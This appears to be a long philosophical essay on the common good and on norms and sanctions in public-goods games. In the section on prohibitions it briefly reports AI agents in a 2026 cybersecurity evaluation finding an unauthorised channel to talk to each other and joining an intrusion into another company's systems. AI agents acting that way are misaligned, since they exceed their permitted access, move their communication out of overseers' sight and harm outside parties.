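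Lecouteux (2016), in *The Fable of the Beekeepers*, makes a related criticism of welfare economics. He compares the imaginary planner who maximises total welfare to a beekeeper who designs a hive to get the most honey. The planner treats people as producers of welfare and does not ask them what their society should aim at. Lecouteux would leave that question to democratic debate. But citizens would still have to decide whether Cass's loss outweighs Ann's and Bob's gains, so the rules for combining goods remain relevant even without a planner.

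### Rousseau's general will

Jean-Jacques Rousseau rejected one kind of summing in *The Social Contract* (1762), before Bentham wrote. He distinguished the *will of all*, which is only the sum of what people want for themselves, from the *general will*, which aims at the interest they share. He proposed to get from the first to the second by taking away the private wishes that cancel one another out.

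The drivers on the rush-hour road show how this could work. Each of the 4,000 would most like a ban on using the link that exempts only that driver. These exemptions conflict, because the other 3,999 drivers oppose each one. Without the exemptions, the ban applies to everybody, and every driver is better off than with no rule.

Rousseau also held that citizens should vote on whether a law serves the interest they have in common, not on whether it suits them individually. He warned that factions distort the result because their members vote for the faction's interest, and he held that a true law must come from all and apply to all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* places him in a tradition that understands the common good in terms of what members of a community owe one another. A sum of welfare can be defined without reference to any such relationship.

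Rousseau objects to adding up what people want for themselves. Utilitarians do something slightly different. Bentham adds up how well people's lives would go, and a voter could support the policy with the highest sum even if it left them worse off. Still, the two views can disagree. If Ann and Bob outvote Cass to get B because it suits them, Rousseau would regard the decision as the victory of a faction, even though B has the highest sum.

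His own test is less helpful where interests conflict. All three farmers do better under any of the rules than under none, but Ann and Bob do better under C than under A, and Cass does better under A than under C. If we cancel these opposing interests, only their shared interest in having some rule remains, and that is not enough to decide between A and C.

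## The common good as supervening on individual goods

People who disagree about how to combine individual goods may still agree that individual goods are all that matter. One person might rank the farmers' outcomes by their sum and another by the lowest figure, but both think that how well the group is doing depends only on how well Ann, Bob and Cass are each doing. Philosophers call this kind of dependence *supervenience*. Some people who say that the common good is more than individual goods mean only that it isn't their sum, which is compatible with supervenience. Others mean that it doesn't supervene on individual goods.

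### What supervenience implies

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), A supervenes on B if two things cannot differ in A without also differing in B. Suppose a forger copies an El Greco painting molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, so these supervene on the arrangement of molecules. It may sell for a different price, because the price also depends on who painted it.

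If the common good supervenes on individual goods, any two situations in which the farmers' levels of well-being are 12, 12 and 9 must be equally good for the group. We could then list every possible combination of individual goods with one value for the common good beside each, and such a list is a function. Conversely, if the common good is a function of individual goods, it supervenes on them, because a function always gives the same output for the same input. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* calls supervenience and determination two sides of the same coin. The sum, the average and maximin are all functions of individual goods, so the common good supervenes on individual goods under every aggregate conception.

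Supervenience does not determine which function is right, or even ensure that it is sensible. Suppose the common good is the sum of individual goods minus twice the gap between the best-off and worst-off person. If three people are each at 10, the common good is 30. If Ann rises to 12 and the other two stay at 10, it falls to 32 − 4 = 28, although Ann has gained and nobody has lost. A function that ranked societies higher the more miserable their members were would also satisfy supervenience. To exclude it, we need a further assumption, such as the Pareto principle.

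Someone can be sure that the common good depends only on how individuals' lives go, even if they don't know the formula. Similarly, many people believe that two physically identical people would have the same thoughts, though nobody can say exactly which brain states go with which thoughts. An aggregate conception is more ambitious because it offers a rule that we can apply.

Supervenience also doesn't show which of two things explains the other. A sphere's surface area and volume, for example, each supervene on the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* reports an early worry that supervenience may only be a sign that one thing determines another. Philosophers now more often speak of *grounding*, where one fact holds because of another. The common good and individual goods might always vary together because a good society makes its members' lives good, rather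 than the reverse.

Still, supervenience rules some norms out. Suppose a village requires every house to fly a flag, and nobody's life goes better or worse as a result. If the common good supervenes on how well individuals' lives go, the rule does nothing for the common good, even if the village looks better.

### Two villages with equal welfare

How much supervenience rules out depends on its *base*, the facts that the common good is supposed to depend on. Suppose there are two villages, Highfield and Lowfield, each with three farmers whose well-being is 10. One night a storm shifts the stream in Highfield, which takes good land from Cass and adds it to Ann's farm. In Lowfield, Ann shifts the stream herself by digging a channel during the storm, and everyone blames the weather. The farmers' levels of well-being are now 12, 10 and 8 in both villages. Is Lowfield worse?

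| What the base contains | Can Lowfield be worse than Highfield? |
|---|---|
| Welfare | No, because the three lives go equally well in both |
| Welfare and relations | Yes, while Ann is deceiving Cass |
| Welfare, relations and rights | Yes, even if Ann has forgotten what she did, because Cass still has a claim to the land |
| All of these and history | Yes, even if the law no longer recognises the claim |

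Someone who wants to keep the common good supervening on welfare alone has two replies. The first is that the villages are equally good, but Ann acted wrongly in Lowfield. On this view, how well a society is doing is a separate question from what its members may do to one another. Premise 6 of the numbered argument is compatible with this reply, because it supports promoting the common good only by permissible means. The second reply is that being robbed is bad for Cass even if she never finds out, so her welfare in Lowfield is slightly below 8. This resembles Broome's treatment of unfairness as a harm, and it carries the same risk of making the theory empty.

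Widening the base makes supervenience easier to accept but less informative. If the base contains every fact about a society, the claim is only that two societies alike in every respect are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* discusses a thesis almost as modest, that two situations cannot differ ethically without some natural difference. Many philosophers find this thesis plausible. Highfield and Lowfield differ naturally, since Ann dug a channel in only one of them. People can therefore accept the thesis and still deny that the common good supervenes on welfare.

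### The discursive dilemma

Supervenience can also hold for a whole set of facts when it fails for each fact separately. The clearest examples come from group judgements. Suppose three judges must decide whether a merchant owes damages. By law, he is liable if and only if he agreed to deliver goods by Monday and failed to do so.

| | Did he agree to deliver by Monday? | Did he fail to deliver by Monday? | Is he liable? |
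|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority accepts both conditions for liability and rejects liability, an inconsistency known as the *discursive dilemma*. The court can restore consistency by voting only on the two conditions and drawing the conclusion from the results, but then the merchant is liable even though two of the three judges think he isn't.

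Now suppose that Judge 3 changes his mind about both conditions and agrees with Judge 2 that the merchant promised to deliver by Monday and delivered by then. All three judges keep their opinions on liability, but the court's verdict changes to not liable because a majority now thinks that the merchant delivered on time.

In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, Christian List distinguishes two ways a group's views can supervene on its members' views. Under *propositionwise* supervenience, the group's view on a question depends only on its members' views on that question. Under *holistic* supervenience, it may also depend on their views on connected questions. List and Pettit (2006) argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group generally needs the holistic kind. There are exceptions, such as a court that always follows Judge 1. It would be consistent and decide each question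 separately, but it would ignore the other two judges.

List concludes that the views of a group agent supervene on individuals without being straightforwardly reducible to them, much as some philosophers think the mind supervenes on the brain. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that this does not follow, because a group's view on one question may depend on its members' views on other questions and still be easy to work out from them. The objection is convincing for the court, since anyone who knows its procedure and the judges' votes on the two conditions can predict its verdict. It is less clear that anyone could do this for a state or a large company, whose decisions depend on committees, officials and habits.

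With a group's good, too, it may be impossible to judge one part of the group's life in isolation. Suppose a rule about water gives Ann 8 and Cass 2, while a rule about grazing gives Ann 2 and Cass 8. Each rule looks unfair by itself, but together they give both farmers 10. Anyone who cares about the worst-off person has to look at water and grazing together.

However, the argument for holism does not apply to wellbeing. The court needs a holistic procedure because its judgements may otherwise contradict one another, which levels of wellbeing cannot do. The discursive dilemma is therefore no evidence against adding up individuals' wellbeing.

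A group can have its own judgements without having a good of its own. List defines an agent as something that has beliefs and goals and can act on them. He allows that a thermostat might qualify in a trivial way, but nothing can go well or badly for a thermostat. A court can reach a verdict that most of its members reject, but if the government abolishes the court, the people who suffer are those who needed its protection or worked there.

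### Taylor's irreducibly social goods

In "Irreducibly Social Goods" (*Philosophical Arguments*, 1995), the philosopher Charles Taylor criticises the assumption that every good must belong to some individual. A dam is good only because it protects people from floods, and any other protection that worked as well would do. As Rothfork explains in *Notes, Questions & Answers*, Taylor denies that a culture is an instrument like the dam. A musician's excellence exists only against a background of shared practices and standards, so we can't describe the benefit first and then look for the most efficient way to get it. Taylor argues that if the excellence is worth having, the culture is worth having for itself.

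Taylor also distinguishes goods that are good *for us* from goods that are merely good for me and for you. When two people pay for a dam, each gets safety that would be the same if the other did not have it. A friendship, by contrast, cannot exist for only one of the friends, and even a joke can be better when people laugh at it together.

This is a good argument against treating people as if their lives could go well in isolation, but it does not refute supervenience. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a welfare level of 10 with their friendship and 8 without it. The friendship cannot be divided into Ann's part and Bob's part, but its value is still reflected in how well their lives go. To refute supervenience on welfare, Taylor would need two societies in which everyone's life goes equally well but one is better because of its culture. An example might be a language that dies out, though its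 last speakers' grandchildren live just as well speaking another. Many people would regret this, but they may regret it as the loss of something valuable in itself, like a species of bird, rather than as a loss to the society.

The argument is a bigger problem for theories with a narrow view of what individuals have. The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach judges a society by what its members are able to do and be. Gore (1997), in *Irreducibly social goods and the informational basis of Amartya Sen's capability approach*, argues that the approach must therefore base its judgements only on properties of individuals. A list of each villager's abilities might then omit the shared practices that make those abilities worth having.

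### Aristotelian and natural-law accounts

Aristotle thought that citizens have a common good because they can live the best life only together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the common good, by Waheed Hussain and Margaret Kohn, he thought this life centred on activities such as philosophy and music, along with the statesmanship and education that make them possible. Hussain and Kohn compare it to a good university, whose members maintain libraries and sports fields so that they can all take part in its life. But the shared facilities in Aristotle's ideal city included slaves to work the common land, so a community can pursue a rich common good at the expense of people it does not count as members.

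Philosophers in the natural-law tradition, which holds that reason can discover what is good for human beings, disagree about how this common good relates to individual goods. *The Distinctive Common Good* (2016) takes up three conceptions that the philosopher Mark Murphy distinguished:

- *Instrumental.* The common good is the set of conditions that people need in order to pursue their own reasonable aims. John Finnis defends this view and counts the protection of human rights as a fundamental part of the common good.
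- *Aggregative.* The common good consists of the goods of all the community's members. This is Murphy's own view.
- *Distinctive.* The common good is the good of the community as a whole, such as its justice or peace, and is different from its members' goods taken together.

Murphy argues that the instrumental conception depends on the aggregative one, because the conditions matter only for the sake of the lives they make possible. He also thinks the distinctive good is redundant. If everyone in a community is flourishing, it is hard to see what reason for action the good of the community as a whole could add.

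*The Distinctive Common Good* defends the distinctive conception with an Aristotelian account on which the good of a political community is justice. In one of its examples, from Michael Pakaluk, homesteaders band together against an outside threat. The group may call one of them away from his own farm, while the farm is under attack, to hold a position that matters more for the defence of all. Any view on which the group could not ask this of him gives up the traditional idea of the common good.

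But the aggregative view can also require him to go. If holding the position saves five farms and he loses one, the total is higher when he goes. The example is therefore an objection to simple self-interest but not to aggregation. The two views differ over his reason for going, which is the larger total on the aggregative view and the defence he shares with his neighbours on the other.

Natural-law theorists also limit what a community may ask of its members. Drawing on Jacques Maritain, *The Distinctive Common Good* suggests that the common good can require people to give up material goods such as health, income and occupation, but not personal goods such as moral integrity and virtue. For instance, a town may conscript a man to fight a flood at some risk to his health, but it may not require him to give false evidence against a neighbour to calm a mob.

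Whether the distinctive good supervenes on individual goods depends on whether living justly with others is part of each citizen's own good. If it is, as Socrates holds in the *Republic*, then a just community and an unjust one must differ in how well their members' lives go, and the common good supervenes on individual goods. An Aristotelian can still add that the citizens' lives go well because the community is just. If justice is not part of anyone's own good, the common good does not supervene on welfare, and Highfield can be better than Lowfield although nobody in it lives better.

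### The common good of an association

Thakkar (2022), in *Working for the Common Good*, starts from *purposive associations*, which are groups, such as a book club, a university community or a state, held together by some activity. Something is for the common good of an association if its members have reason to endorse it from the point of view of their roles in it. This account gives welfare no special place. It builds on Brian Barry's distinction between a person's interests in some capacity, for example as a motorist or a citizen, and that person's net interests.

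On this account, the common good does not supervene on the welfare of the members. Suppose volunteers in a poverty-relief organisation send money abroad and never hear what became of it. Their lives go equally well whether the money feeds a village or disappears on the way, but only in the first case have they achieved their common good. By contrast, Thakkar thinks that three strangers who rescue a drowning child together act for good moral reasons but not for a common good, because they form no association before or after the rescue. For the same reason, he denies that all sentient beings together have a common good, and thinks that humanity has one only potentially.

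Thakkar also accepts that a gang of hired killers has a common good, which its members promote by buying weapons and stalking their victims. He doesn't require an association's purpose to be good, because he thinks the common good would then be no different from morality in general. His account helps explain what people ask when they urge a colleague to think of the team. But it doesn't fit premise 6, because promoting the common good of a gang, or of a cartel that overcharges its customers, is not desirable. Anyone who uses Thakkar's idea in the argument for norms has to show separately that the association's purpose is worth pursuing.

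### The relational account

Hussain and Kohn hold that members of a community, because of their relationship, have a special obligation to maintain certain facilities for one another. The common good consists of these facilities and the common interests they serve. A family home is part of a family's common good because family members owe it to one another to look after their shared interest in shelter. Citizens have a less intimate relationship, but it also obliges them to maintain things like courts, schools and clean air.

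The common good differs from what economists call a *public good*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as a standard example, because one person's protection does not reduce another's and nobody can exclude a resident from it. A good can meet both conditions whether or not anyone owes it to anyone else. A firework display over a town meets them, but the townspeople may have no duty to provide one. A public library can be part of the common good even though it could easily turn people away. Hussain and Kohn also count support for universities and the arts as part of the common good, even though this may not be in each citizen's individual interest.

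Hussain and Kohn also distinguish *communal* from *distributive* conceptions of the common good. A communal conception asks people to set aside their private and group interests and consider what they need as citizens. In a debate about trade, they would ask what makes the economy productive or the country secure, not what helps their own industry. Hussain and Kohn compare this to a family whose house is on fire, who should save the house without worrying about whose room gets the most water. A distributive conception accepts that groups have competing interests and applies a principle for dividing benefits among them. Joshua Cohen, for example, uses Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they do as much as possible for the least advantaged.

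A communal conception is rarely enough, for the same reason Rousseau's test was not enough for the three farmers. Their common interest in a clean stream can settle whether to let a tannery open upstream, but not how to share the water. Rawls combined the two approaches. He wanted citizens to judge institutions by their common interests as far as possible, on matters such as public health and national defence, and to turn to the difference principle mainly where those interests did not settle the question. Hussain and Kohn suggest he may have valued the solidarity of citizens who each work for the others' interests in exactly the same way, a solidarity that is lost when institutions favour one group, even the poorest.

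### The private society

Philosophers call a society *private* if its members care only about their own lives, families and friends. Relational and aggregate views disagree most sharply about whether anything is wrong with such a society. In Hussain and Kohn's version, high salaries attract people to become judges and legislators, and close surveillance gives them an incentive to do the job properly. Every important public role is filled, but nobody cares about the rule of law or the strangers it protects.

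One answer is that incentives eventually fail. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, which hurt his career. A society needs some officials who will refuse such orders, and it can't always make refusing serve their interests. This is a strong practical reason to want public spirit, but an aggregate view can accept it. Mill, for example, thought citizens should take an active interest in public affairs because this was part of the arrangement that would produce the most happiness.

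On the relational view, something would be wrong even if the incentives never failed. Parents who fed and clothed their children only to avoid a fine would be failing them, and Hussain and Kohn think that citizens who serve one another only for pay are failing in a similar way. The comparison gives the relational view limited support, because an aggregate view can also explain what is wrong with the parents. A child's life goes much worse without a parent's love, even if the child never goes hungry. But it is far from obvious that a pensioner's life goes worse because the clerk who pays out her pension on time is thinking only of his salary. If her life goes no worse, defenders of the relational view have to hold that the society is defective in a way that is bad for nobody.

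### Must everything good be good for someone?

Many people find that hard to believe. They think that one situation cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone. The philosopher Larry Temkin calls this claim the Slogan and rejects it. If the Slogan is true, a private society in which everyone lives as well as they would in a public-spirited one is no worse. The Slogan also protects people from having to make sacrifices for the glory of a nation when no one benefits.

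Egalitarians have a reason to reject the Slogan. If inequality is bad in itself, then lowering Ann's well-being from 12 to 10 when Bob and Cass are at 10 makes things better in one respect, though it helps nobody. Defenders of the Slogan take this as proof that equality has no value in itself. An egalitarian can reply that the improvement in equality is real but smaller than Ann's loss, so nobody should lower her well-being.

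Even if the egalitarian is right, supervenience can still hold, because how equal the farmers are depends entirely on how well each of them is doing. The sum minus twice the gap rises from 28 to 30 when Ann falls to 10. This measure violates the Slogan, but it is still a function of individual goods. The Slogan is therefore a stronger claim than supervenience, and someone can reject it without believing in any good beyond the pattern of individual lives.

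Parfit raised a different problem for the Slogan. Suppose a society uses up its resources, and this changes who meets and has children, so that after two centuries no one alive would have existed otherwise. Their lives are worth living, but much poorer than those other people would have had if the society had conserved its resources. The policy is not worse for them, since they would never have been born without it. Most people still think it was the worse policy, and the sum of individual goods is also lower under it if both policies lead to equally many people.

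G. E. Moore's idea of *organic wholes* challenges supervenience on welfare more directly. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that an unseen beautiful object has little value, as does mere consciousness, but that the conscious enjoyment of a beautiful object has great value. In the same way, Ann's gain of 2 may be good when a storm causes it and bad when it is part of a theft. Lowfield would then be worse than Highfield even though the same three lives go equally well in both.

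Under Moore's principle, the value of a society still depends on its members. What happens in Lowfield is something Ann does to Cass, so the common good can supervene on the villagers' welfare together with their relations and history. But it is hard to know when a whole has extra value, and anyone can defend a favourite institution by declaring it an organic whole. The claim is most credible when, as with theft, we can point to a particular person who has a complaint, and nobody in the well-run private society has a complaint as clear as Cass's.

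### Changing behaviour or changing what people care about

On an aggregate view, norms need only change what people do. New York's toll reduces congestion just as much when a driver stays at home to save $9 as when she does so to spare other people's time. Her motives matter only if they affect how she or others will act, or how well their lives go. On a relational view, members should also care about their common interests. If every driver who stayed at home did so only to avoid the toll, citizens would still not be treating one another as they should, even if the roads were clear.

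Relational views rarely require this concern all the time. According to Hussain and Kohn, Hegel thought that people could follow their own interests in the market as long as the laws governing it came from public debate about common interests. Marx thought this wasn't enough, because people who respond to prices never reason together about what to produce. Joseph Heath takes the more limited view that businesses must look beyond their private interests where externalities and other market failures would lead to bad results. On his view, the factory beside the laundry would have a duty to fit the cheaper filter whether or not smoke was taxed.

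The two views can also recommend different norms. Michael Walzer argues that citizens should defend their country as a shared enterprise, in which some fight and others treat the wounded or look after children. Suppose a country instead let private firms hire mercenaries and sell protection, and it would be just as safe and everyone's life would go just as well. On an aggregate view, neither arrangement would be better. On Walzer's view, the market arrangement would be wrong because the rich could buy safety and leave the danger to others, so there is a case for a norm of sharing the burden even if it makes nobody safer. But if the mercenaries would save a thousand lives, a defender of the relational view has to say whether sharing the burden is worth that many deaths, and the idea of a civic relationship does not answer that question.

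## Constraining choices: prohibitions and sanctions

Whatever the common good consists of, a norm promotes it only if people act differently because of the norm. Under Premise 5, the improvement must also be worth more than the norm costs. In the contribution game, the group gains 48 if all four players give everything, so a norm that achieved this but cost 50 to enforce would not be worth having.

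### Removing an option or penalising it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding contrasts fencing a commons, which makes unrestricted grazing impossible, with Hobbes's solution, which leaves people able to break the rules but makes breaking them too risky to be worthwhile. Locked gates and software with no command for the forbidden act also remove options. Most legal prohibitions leave the forbidden option available. People can still steal where theft is illegal, but they risk prison.

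Removing an option means that nobody has to catch offenders. Many governments make employers deduct income tax from wages before paying workers. If an organiser of the contribution game similarly put each player's 20 directly into the pool, everyone would get 32 without inspections or fines. Removing an option also works on people whom penalties don't deter, such as those who are drunk, desperate or sure that nobody will catch them.

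But removing an option also stops people who have good reason to use it. A barrier across the link between A and B would bring the morning trip back to 65 minutes, but it would also block an ambulance that needed the link. With a fine instead, the ambulance could get through and its driver could ask for an exemption afterwards.

It is also hard to foresee every way of doing something. In July 2026, OpenAI meant about 1,200 AI agents to work separately during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that the agents found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had made the option of communicating harder to find but had not removed it. Physical barriers often have the same weakness. A fence only delays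 someone with wire cutters, so its owner will usually want a penalty for cutting it as well.

### Social laws for artificial agents

Computer scientists can study the removal of options precisely, because a programmer can ensure that a robot never performs a given action. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, imagined a building with many mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. A single programmer could plan every robot's movements, but would have to start again whenever someone added a robot. The robots could instead move freely and negotiate whenever two were about to collide, but they might have to negotiate at every step. As a compromise, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that the designers impose *social laws*, such as keeping to the right of every path, and otherwise leave each programmer free.

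In their model, a social law lists actions and the conditions under which each is forbidden. The designer also chooses the situations that an agent may need to move between, such as being at different workstations. A law is *useful* if every agent can get from any of these situations to any other by a plan that is certain to succeed, whatever the other agents do within the law.

Suppose robots travel at the same speed in both directions along a two-lane corridor. If the law forbids nothing, no robot has a plan that is certain to work, because another may come towards it in whichever lane it chooses. If the law forbids all movement, the robots never collide, but none can reach the other end. If it forbids each robot only the lane on its left, every robot can be sure of reaching the other end. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer options.

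Two useful laws can differ greatly in how much they burden the agents. Shoham and Tennenholtz considered robots on a square grid. Under one law, all the robots follow a single winding circuit through every position. They never collide, even if they cannot sense one another, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may have to pass through nearly 10,000 positions to reach an adjacent one. Another law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, sets up one-way main roads with priority rules at the junctions. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a journey the length of one side takes about three times as long as it would for a robot alone. On long journeys the robots use hardly any extra energy.

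Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, therefore proposed looking for useful laws that restrict agents as little as possible, so that agents can adapt when their goals or abilities change. Ågotnes (2012), in *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, added the cost of putting a law into effect, and treated choosing a law as balancing such costs against the designer's objectives. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But they also found easier special cases, and a designer needs to solve the problem only once, before the robots start work.

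The test of usefulness depends only on whether each agent can reach its goals, so it avoids the dispute about how to combine individual goods. This works for the robots because they can all reach their goals as long as they don't collide. But Ann, Bob and Cass all want more water from the same stream, and no law can give each of them as much as they want.

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every agent obeys the law, and left open how vulnerable their societies would be to agents that did not. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) addresses this problem for agents that judge each option by its worst possible result. A law is *stable* only if no agent can guarantee itself a better result by breaking it while the others obey. Keeping to the right meets this condition, since a robot that moves to the left risks a collision.

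A law that everyone must give all 20 to the pool fails the test, because a player who breaks it by giving nothing gains 12. That gain is the same whatever the others give, so no stable law for this game can guarantee anyone more than 20. The law could work for robots that cannot disobey, but for people, or for robots whose owners write their own programs, it would work only if something changed the payoffs.

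### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that an inspector catches a player who gives nothing with probability *q* and imposes a penalty of *s*. Free riding still gains the player 12, but it now costs *q* × *s* on average. A player who cares only about average payoffs has no reason to free ride if

*q* × *s* ≥ 12.

If a penalty more than meets this condition, each player does better by giving, whatever the others do. The players only have to believe that the penalty will be imposed, whereas Hume's two neighbours had to trust each other.

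With a larger penalty, a group can inspect players less often and deter violations just as well. Suppose checking one player costs 10. If the penalty deters everyone, nobody pays it, and the group's only expense is checking.

| Chance of checking each player | Smallest penalty that deters | Average cost of checking all four | Group's gain after this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 24 | 20 | 28 |
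| 1/4 | 48 | 10 | 38 |
| 1/10 | 120 | 4 | 44 |

The economist Gary Becker made this point about crime in 1968. People can lose only what they have, which limits the policy his point seems to recommend, rare inspections with enormous penalties. A player who free rides while the others give everything ends up with 44. If the inspector can take no more than that, the chance of detection has to be at least 12/44, or about 27%, so the last two rows of the table are not feasible.

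Mistakes are another reason to avoid enormous penalties. If the inspector also penalises players who gave everything, with probability *e*, then giving no longer keeps a player safe. The penalty now deters only if

(*q* − *e*) × *s* ≥ 12.

If free riders have a 60% chance of being caught and the penalty is 24, their expected penalty is 14.4, which is enough to deter free riding. If 20% of those who give everything are also penalised, their expected penalty is 4.8. Free riding then raises the expected penalty by only 9.6, which is not enough to deter it. Penalising innocent people is unfair to them and also weakens everyone's reason to comply.

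People rarely make such calculations, but they seem to respond to both quantities. In *The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior*, Shen, Cai and Wu (2025) combined studies with 10,289 participants and found that people behaved more prosocially when outsiders intervened, such as by punishing an offender or compensating a victim. The effect was larger when the intervention was stronger or more likely. This is the direction the formula predicts, though it doesn't show that people multiply the two quantities. A fine can also weaken people's sense that they ought to give, whereas the formula assumes that a penalty doesn't change their other motives.

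Even when penalties work, a group that relies on them exchanges one free-rider problem for a milder one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, because it spends resources that it could have saved if its members had been willing to contribute anyway. The loss is greater when people break the norm and the group has to carry out its threats. A fine paid into the common pool only transfers money, but a prison sentence leaves the prisoner worse off and costs taxpayers money.

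### Who bears the cost of punishing

Where there is no inspector, the members have to punish one another. Suppose that a player can pay 1 to take 3 from someone else, as in many experiments. A penalty of 12 costs the punisher 4. If it makes a free rider give 20 in the next round, each of the other three players gets 8 more from the pool. The punisher gains 4 after paying for the penalty, less than the 8 gained by each of the two players who did nothing. Punishing is therefore itself a contribution to a public good. Leaving it to others, as the households near the factory would, is called *second-order free riding*.

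The problem is fairly mild in this small group, since a player who expects nobody else to punish gains 4 by punishing. It is much worse in the group of 40 that shares the same return of 1.6 per unit. Free riding there gains a player 19.2, so a penalty large enough to prevent it costs the punisher 6.4. The offender's next contribution brings each of the others only 0.8, so no self-interested member would punish. If players will never meet again, a self-interested player has no reason to punish in a group of any size.

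One solution is to share the burden of punishing. Coleman distinguished *heroic* sanctioning, where one person bears the whole burden of punishing an offender, from *incremental* sanctioning, where many people each add a little. In the group of four, each of the three givers could spend about 1.33 to take 4 from the free rider. If one of them dropped out, the penalty would fall to 8 and no longer deter him. She would save 1.33 and lose 8, so it is in her interest to do her share. This works only if every share is needed. In a large neighbourhood, it makes no difference to an offender whether 149 or 150 people refuse to greet him. But neighbours can also praise those who confront offenders, which takes very little effort, and Coleman thought such encouragement could produce zeal instead of free riding.

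Hobbes's solution was a sovereign who punishes on everyone's behalf. Suppose the four players each pay 5 for a guard who penalises free riders. Each then ends up with 32 − 5 = 27. Nobody can avoid paying for the guard, because the guard also penalises anyone who tries. But a guard who can collect 5 from each player can also collect 11. Each player would then have 21, still more than the 20 they would have without a guard, so the fact that everyone gains does little to limit what the guard takes. Hobbes thought the sovereign's power had to be unlimited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, political scientists have mostly rejected this, because a ruler who is free to persecute opponents gives people more reason to fight over who rules.

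In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod suggested a solution without a ruler: a *metanorm*, or norm of punishing those who fail to punish. In his computer simulation, each of 20 agents had opportunities to cheat, which gained it 3 points and took 1 from each of the others. An agent that saw someone cheat could give up 2 points to make the cheater lose 9. The more successful agents left more copies of themselves, with occasional random changes in how boldly they cheated and how readily they punished. Without the metanorm, agents that punished did worse than those that left it to others, so punishment tended to die out and cheating spread.

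Axelrod then let agents punish anyone who had seen an offence and ignored it. As before, the punisher lost 2 and the punished agent lost 9. Under this metanorm, an agent does better to punish an offence than to ignore it if ignoring it carries more than a 2/9 chance (about 22%) of being punished. In the runs with the metanorm, agents punished readily and cheating nearly disappeared.

Metanorms leave open who punishes those who ignore a failure to punish. Axelrod avoided an endless series of further norms by assuming that agents are as ready to punish bystanders as they are to punish cheats. But agents would lose less by punishing only the cheats, and nothing in the argument from self-interest rules this out. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt Axelrod's simulation in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005) and found that they could get the opposite results by running it for longer,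 slightly changing its parameters or replacing some arbitrary assumptions. Metanorms may well support some norms, but the simulation is weak evidence that they generally do.

### What happens when people can punish

All these solutions are for agents who punish only when it benefits them, but many people punish even when it doesn't. Fehr and Gächter's 112 students also played ten rounds of the contribution game in which they could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing what each had contributed. In groups whose members changed every round, the average contribution was 11.5 out of 20, compared with 3.7 without punishment. In groups that stayed together, it was 17.0, compared with 7.5, and it reached 18.2 in the last round. Punishment used up much of the benefit in the early rounds, but the players later contributed more and needed to punish less.

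Players in a lasting group might punish because they expect to gain from it later. To exclude this motive, Fehr and Gächter ran another experiment, reported in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), in which 240 students played six rounds and never met the same person twice. A player could pay 1 money unit to take 3 from another. If a punished free rider gave more in the next round, other players would benefit, but not the punisher. Even so, 84% of the students punished at least once. In about three quarters of the punishments, someone who had given more than average punished someone who had given less than average. Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger at free riders. Second-order free riding is therefore a smaller problem for actual people than for purely self-interested ones, at least when punishers give up little and face little risk.

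However, people sometimes punish those who contribute. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had 1,120 people in sixteen places play the same kind of game in groups of four. When players could punish, the average gift ranged from 18.0 in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. In some places, including Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, players often punished people who had given at least as much as they had themselves. One likely motive is revenge, since high contributors are the most likely to have punished others earlier. Such punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

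In the deterrence condition, punishing people who give raises *e*, the chance that someone who gives will suffer anyway. The participants were mostly university students, so the results may not represent their whole societies, but they show that the same rules can have very different effects in different groups. In *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, Balliet and Van Lange (2013) combined the results of many experiments and found that punishment increased cooperation more in societies where people trusted one another more.

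Punishment can make people give more without making them better off. When a player pays 1 to take 3 from another, the group loses 4. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested whether punishment makes people better off, with 7,100 participants in 360 versions of the game. The versions differed in 14 respects, including the size of the group, the number of rounds and whether the players could talk. Each version with punishment had an otherwise identical version without it, so any systematic difference between the two was due to punishment.

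In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised the average gift from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody gives and 1 is what it earns if everyone gives everything. In the four-player game, this would be like falling from 28.5 to 27.6 per person. In a second wave, average earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

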